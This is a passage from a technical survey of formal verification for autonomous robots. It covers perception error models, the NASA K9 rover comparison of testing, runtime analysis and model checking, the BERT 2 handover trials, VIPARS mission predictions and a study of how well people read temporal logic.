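The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. The table shows the highest probability that the aircraft strays during 40 time steps, given a probability of at least 0.9 that it starts on the line and pointing along it.

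| Images used for the error rates | Probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright | 0.030 |
| Dark | 0.551 |
| Both, pooled | 0.307 |

An engineer with only the pooled figure would greatly underestimate the danger in the dark. Watson and colleagues avoid this by building a separate model for each condition and joining them in sequence. With bright light for the first half and darkness for the second, the probability is 0.323. They also give a rule that bounds the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. But somebody must still list the conditions and collect images of each, including, for example, a wet taxiway that reflects the lights.

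Splitting the data also reduces a second problem, that the model treats errors as independent once the aircraft's state is known. Real errors may repeat, so trying again may not help, as with the door that stays shut all day. If the delivery robot's detector misses obstacles in 10 percent of images, the probability of missing an obstacle in three consecutive images is 0.001 if the misses are independent. It is 0.1 if the detector always misses the same tenth of obstacles, such as grey boxes against grey walls.

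The closest study to the stopping robot is *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025). In it, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues model emergency braking in a car that uses the YOLO11 object detector in the CARLA driving simulator. They give each error probability as a range, which allows for limited data, as in the door example, and for detection that varies within one state of the model. For example, a state might cover all distances from 10 to 20 metres, and a detector might do much better at 10 than at 20. An average for the whole state could make the car look safer than it is when the obstacle is near 20 metres away.

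Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their models don't overestimate the car's safety. This held in their experiments, while simpler models overestimated it. The guarantee covers conditions like those in the data, so results from a simulator are weak evidence about a real camera facing the sun.

A different environment can invalidate any of these models. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by reporting two numbers. The first is a lower bound on the probability that the system behaves safely if its errors stay within the model's ranges. The second is the probability that the errors stay within those ranges in the new environment, based on data collected there.

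They tested the second number on a simulated vehicle that heads for a point whose position it can only estimate. In four sets of data from the original environment, the number was between 0.65 and 0.78, and the vehicle always succeeded. In ten environments where the estimates had a large constant error, the number was zero, and the vehicle succeeded in 2.5 to 50.5 percent of runs.

The method therefore recognised every large change. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes, which an engineer is most likely to overlook, because they couldn't establish whether the model still covered them. The test vehicle also had no camera, and its errors were artificial. The second number is a median over all the model's states, so it could stay high even if a detector failed at close range, in a third of the states.

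### Faults of choice and faults of sensing

A proof about an agent's beliefs doesn't cover these other links, but it helps engineers separate two kinds of fault. Suppose the delivery robot hits someone and its log shows that the agent never believed there was an obstacle. If AJPF has checked the agent, engineers can look for the fault in the camera, the network or the code that produces beliefs. If the log shows that the agent had the belief but didn't order a stop, either the check was wrong or the robot wasn't running the program that AJPF checked. After replacing the camera, engineers have to measure the detector's errors again, but they don't have to repeat the proof as long as the agent receives the same kinds of belief.

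The reply is strongest in the case Dennis and colleagues had in mind, where an agent replaces a human operator and nothing else changes. Kamali and colleagues say the agent corresponds in part to the driver's decisions. A faulty instrument can also mislead a remote pilot, and investigators would distinguish that from a bad decision.

The argument from past safe use is weaker for a car, because automation also replaces the driver's eyes. The new cameras and networks have no record of safe use with a human in charge, so engineers can't treat them as already trusted. A human may also notice that a reading looks wrong, for example because a fuel gauge hasn't moved for an hour. An agent does this only if somebody has programmed it to, and verifying a property about its beliefs won't reveal that this check is missing.

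### What certifiers ask for

The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues argues that testing and simulation alone don't provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. Kamali and colleagues argue that the evidence should be about the actual program in each vehicle rather than a model derived from it, which is why they accepted the 12 hours AJPF took. These are the researchers' views of what regulators need, and neither paper reports that a regulator has accepted such a proof.

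According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, many standards for safety-critical systems also use safety integrity levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. For equipment in continuous use, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at its lowest level and fewer than one per 100 million hours at its highest. Probabilistic model checking can help determine whether a design meets such limits. In one early study, researchers used it to check two airbag designs against the relevant standards and find what caused the violations.

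A proof about an agent's beliefs doesn't give a failure rate for the rest of the robot, and the rates measured for neural perception are still far above these limits. Even in bright light, the bound on the taxiing aircraft's chance of straying within 40 time steps was 3 percent.

Luckcuck and colleagues write that reading the inspection rover's localisation code was enough for their paper, but that regulatory approval might need stronger evidence. They suggest driving a physical robot along several routes in a safe test area and measuring whether its position estimate settles within a set time. For the robot to be safe, somebody would also have to compare that estimate with the robot's actual position, although the component's contract doesn't require this comparison.

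## Comparing model checking with testing and with robots in the field

More than 300 hours of system tests failed to reveal the Remote Agent's deadlock, which a model checker later reproduced within a weekend. This is weak evidence of how the two methods compare in general, because the researchers using the model checker already knew there was a fault to find. A fair comparison gives each method the same program, with the same hidden faults, and the same amount of time. NASA researchers attempted one in the early 2000s using the software of a prototype Mars rover.

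### The K9 rover experiment

The K9 was a wheeled test vehicle at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its executive carried out plans of tasks, each with conditions such as "start within 10 seconds of the previous task". In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues gave this executive to four two-person teams.

One team tested the software by running plans and comparing the results with the expected ones. A second used runtime analysis, which checks the record of a run for signs of errors. Its main tool, JPaX, records the order in which threads take locks. If one thread takes lock 1 and then lock 2, and another takes them in the opposite order, each could end up holding the lock the other needs. JPaX reports this risk even if the recorded run had no problems. The third team used Java PathFinder (JPF), the model checker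 on which AJPF is built. The fourth used PolySpace, a commercial static analysis tool that checks C code for errors such as division by zero without running it.

The teams received three successive versions of the program and had 16 hours for each. The researchers had put 12 faults from the project's change history back into the code. They used one as a training example, and another was in code that could never run. The remaining ten were four deadlocks, one data race (two threads using the same variable at the same time, with at least one changing it) and five faults in how the executive carried out plans.

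The table covers the three deadlocks that Brat and colleagues describe individually, the data race and the plan faults.

| Seeded fault | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple deadlock | Found early | Found early | Found early |
| A subtler deadlock, in version 2 only | Missed | Found | Found |
| The most complex deadlock, in version 3 only | Missed | Missed | Found |
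| The data race, in all three versions | Missed | Found in every version | Found in version 3 |
| Five plan faults | Found the fewest | Found the most | In between |

The best evidence for model checking is the most complex deadlock, which JPaX couldn't detect because, as in the Remote Agent, a thread was waiting for a signal rather than a lock. But JPaX found the other concurrency faults with much less effort. It needed no preparation beyond a few test plans, gave no false alarms, and usually produced results on the first day. Brat and colleagues recommend runtime analysis as one of the first techniques to try on new code.

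The teams also found 18 faults that nobody had planted, three of them deadlocks and 15 related to plans. Model checking found only two of the 18, and another team found each of those as well. The testers found two new deadlocks in version 3 by changing the threads' priorities and adding pauses.

The researchers left the new faults out of their comparison because they often couldn't tell whether two reports described the same fault. Double counting probably inflates the other teams' totals, since a tester's report may give only a symptom, while a model checker returns the whole run. But leaving these faults out also removes the evidence least favourable to model checking. The new faults are closer to what an engineer hopes a new method will find, since the developers had already found all the seeded faults by ordinary means.

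### Why the results don't generalise

Brat and colleagues left static analysis out of the comparison because the static analysis team worked on a C version of the program, while the others worked on a Java version. The team also looked for different faults, because those from the project's history didn't suit its tool, PolySpace. It found four logic errors, which PolySpace isn't designed to detect, by reading the code closely while sorting through the tool's warnings.

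The researchers say they can't draw statistically valid conclusions, mainly because they had so few participants. Only one pair used each method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the pair. For example, one member of the runtime analysis team came to know the code almost as well as its developer and found faults just by reading it. The researchers had also assigned participants to the methods they knew best.

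The testing was limited too. The testers skipped tests of individual components for lack of time, used almost no tools, and didn't work through malformed plans systematically, so they missed both of the seeded faults that such plans trigger. A team with a good automatic test generator might have found them. The researchers also included developers of JPF and JPaX, who tried to treat the teams equally but knew these tools better than most organisers would.

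### How the model-checking team worked

The two people who used JPF were doing research on model checking, and one had helped develop the tool. They also had a head start, because the researchers had already translated the core of the executive by hand from C++ into about 7,300 lines of Java and marked stretches of code that JPF could treat as single steps. The researchers had also written a "universal planner" to generate every possible plan up to a chosen size.

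The researchers also used a simplified model of time, in which any operation on time could give any result. With this over-approximation, JPF reported an error almost immediately, and the team spent hours working out that the reported run was impossible. The underlying fault was real, but it took a different run to trigger it.

The team then replaced this treatment of time with its own. The clock started at zero, and each time the program read it, it either stayed the same or moved forward by a random amount, up to a maximum at which it stopped. This is an under-approximation, which leaves out some real runs and can miss faults. JPF happened to still be able to find every seeded plan fault, but the team couldn't have known that. Brat and colleagues think the change was a good decision because it saved so much time on false alarms. That is reasonable if the aim is to find faults, but a search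 that found none would no longer have shown that the executive was free of them.

The team also wrote its properties as assertions, which test a condition at one point in the program, instead of as temporal formulas. An assertion can check that a task started on time, but if the task never starts, the program may never reach the assertion.

Two mistakes in the supplied material caused further trouble. Some stretches were wrongly marked as single steps, which could hide faults. The team noticed this early, but fixing it took a fair amount of its time on version 1. The universal planner also left out some plans, so searches of "all plans" were incomplete, and the team missed a plan fault until somebody discovered the mistake in version 3.

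Preparation took longest for version 1, and false alarms became less frequent with each version as the team learned the code and improved its model. But JPF was slow. It ran almost constantly during versions 2 and 3 while the team adjusted its settings to reach parts of the program it hadn't yet explored.

Ordinary engineers would probably find JPF harder to use than these two specialists did, and they would have to do the translation and other preparation themselves. But they would know their own program, and the specialists said understanding the code was their greatest difficulty. Any team with a deadline will be tempted to take the same shortcuts: a clock that leaves out some timings, simpler properties and an unfinished search. If a team takes these shortcuts and finds no errors, the result is closer to thorough testing than to a proof.

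The experiment led to a better way of combining the methods. The runtime analysis team had a second tool that checked runs against temporal formulas, but often didn't use it, because reading the output of a small plan was quicker than writing formulas for it. The researchers later built a system in which a model checker generates every plan up to a certain size, along with the formulas each plan should satisfy. A monitor then checks the executive as it runs each plan.

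### A robot that hands over objects

Finding faults in software doesn't show whether a model predicts what a physical robot will do. Trinh and colleagues compared their model of five robots with ROS 2 code running only in simulation. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) compared results from the probabilistic model checker PRISM with trials on a real robot.

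The robot, BERT 2, picks up an object and passes it to a person. It lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking the right way, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on the object. The researchers set a strict requirement that at least 95 percent of handovers succeed and a weaker one of 60 percent. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995 percent for the model. Ten volunteers then tried ten handovers each with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 80 and 94 percent, so the robot failed the 95 percent requirement that the model had met.

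The researchers traced the difference by changing the model one step at a time:

| Model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Original, with guessed sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| With error rates measured in the trials | 99.9995% |
| Each sensor gives only one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| The robot also drops 2% of objects | 88.2% |
| The motion-planning software also fails 0.2% of the time | 88.0% |

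Better measurements alone made almost no difference. The original model let each sensor repeat its reading until the result was correct, so sensor errors corrected themselves. In the trials, however, a person who pulled too gently could cause the handover to fail. The model had the same flaw as the earlier example of the door that stays shut all day.

Nearly all the failure rates in the last model came from the same 100 handovers it was checked against, so the final agreement at 88 percent isn't a successful prediction. PRISM just multiplied the matching success rates: 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880. The agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic, though Webster and colleagues argue that it makes the experimental result more trustworthy. To test the revised model, they would have needed a new set of handovers.

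Simulation or physical trials, rather than the model checker PRISM, first revealed each fault. Simulation showed that the robot could drop objects, and later that its control program could crash. The crash happened once in 500 simulated handovers and never in the physical trials. The trials revealed the sensor errors. The robot also broke its speed limit when it reset, in 20 of 98 physical tests according to the table of results (the text swaps the numbers of passes and failures). PRISM couldn't have found this fault because the model didn't include speeds.

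PRISM's advantage was its speed once the model was written. It built the final model in about 70 seconds and checked each property in less than a minute, while 500 simulated handovers at 69 seconds each would take more than nine hours if run one after another. The researchers don't say how long people spent writing and revising the model, which may well have taken longer than the computation.

### Predictions tested on 200 physical missions

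A stronger test is to make the prediction without using the trial results. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues did this in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* for missions such as searching a building for a biological hazard, where a robot may get only one chance.

The tool VIPARS turns a robot's program and a model of its surroundings into equations, then calculates how the probabilities of the robot's possible positions change over time. *Getting it right the first time*, a position paper, explains that VIPARS avoids model checking because of state explosion. The tool's results are still relevant to probabilistic model checking, because both methods rely on a model of the robot's movement, sensors and surroundings.

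In the first mission, two wheeled robots took turns advancing through a laboratory towards a bucket representing the hazard. One to three rubbish bins stood in their way, in positions that varied between trials. A mission succeeded if both robots finished close enough to their goals within a time limit. The team completed both the predictions and the 100 trials before comparing them. In two further missions, with 50 trials each, a single robot followed a series of waypoints using a map and a laser scanner.

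VIPARS's predictions were accurate when the requirements were easy or impossible to meet. In the two-robot mission, at the point where VIPARS first predicted certain success, the robots succeeded in 99 percent of about 100 trials. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent, so "certain" is too strong for a mission with serious consequences.

Between these extremes, the predictions could be badly wrong. For one single-robot mission with a 415-second limit, VIPARS predicted a success rate of 18 percent, but the robot succeeded in 76 percent of trials. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but a small timing error might explain it, because the predicted success rate rises steeply around that limit. For example, if mission times had a standard deviation of five seconds, overestimating the average by about eight seconds, or 2 percent of the mission, would be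 enough to produce the gap.

Lyons and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the disagreements. Their measurements of the robot's movement may have been slightly inaccurate, and VIPARS loses precision because it simplifies its probability distributions to keep the calculation manageable. They didn't test either explanation. They advise operators to avoid requirements in the uncertain range, or to change the robot or the mission until success is nearly certain. That advice is sensible when failure would have severe consequences, but an operator who trusted the 18 percent figure would have cancelled a mission that succeeded three times out of four.

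The predictions can also be very sensitive to the map. In the other single-robot mission, VIPARS predicted that a robot relying only on its wheel measurements would always collide. When the researchers moved the final waypoints by 15 cm, VIPARS predicted that the robot could succeed. They didn't try either version on the physical robot. A prediction that changes this much over 15 cm is useful only if the map and the robot's calibration are accurate to well within that distance.

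### How well people read temporal logic

Someone also has to judge whether a set of formulas captures what the robot should do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this skill with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and formulas that restricted how a team of robots could move. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formulas would win, some could lose, or no such plan existed.

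On average, participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among three answers. They tended to accept the formulas, so they did well when the formulas guaranteed a win and badly when the formulas allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

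This partly supports model checking, because a model checker can automatically work out whether every permitted plan wins. But a person still has to tell the checker what counts as winning and decide whether the formula for it is right. The study suggests that an experienced reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a formula is right, and that engineers should also try the formulas on faulty plans, as described earlier. The result may not apply directly to professional engineers, since most participants had little background in the subject and none had designed the system.

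### What is known about adoption

Model checking is popular with researchers. Azaiez and colleagues found 130 papers that used it and another 31 that combined several formal methods. Those 31 made up 17 percent of the total, compared with 13 percent in the 2019 survey. But these are counts of publications, so we can't tell from them how many robot manufacturers use model checking or whether it saves them money.

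Trinh and colleagues list several reasons why developers avoid formal methods. Developers see these methods as a complicated extra step that adds little value, lack suitable tools and clear guidance, and find it hard to turn a formal model into program code. The K9 experiment supports the last reason, since the researchers had to translate the program before the model-checking team could begin.

Surveys of practitioners cover related subjects, but few seem to cover how much effort robot developers put into model checking or which faults it finds. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) studies people in industry and universities who prove programs correct. It cites a 2020 survey of formal-methods experts in which the main obstacles included lack of expertise, hard-to-use tools and poor performance, and notes that performance is a problem for model checking too. *Runtime Verification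 and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) collected 55 responses to a questionnaire for robotics experts, which covered guidelines for monitoring robots and testing them in the field.

Newer controlled comparisons with testing are also scarce. The five-tool study of the pylon drone, for example, compared model checkers only with one another. A better version of the K9 experiment would have several teams for each method, include engineers who know the code, count the time needed to build the model, and let the teams use language models. Much of the K9 team's effort went into understanding unfamiliar code and working out whether reported errors were real. Language models can now help with both, so the hours from that experiment are a poor guide to how long the same work would take today.
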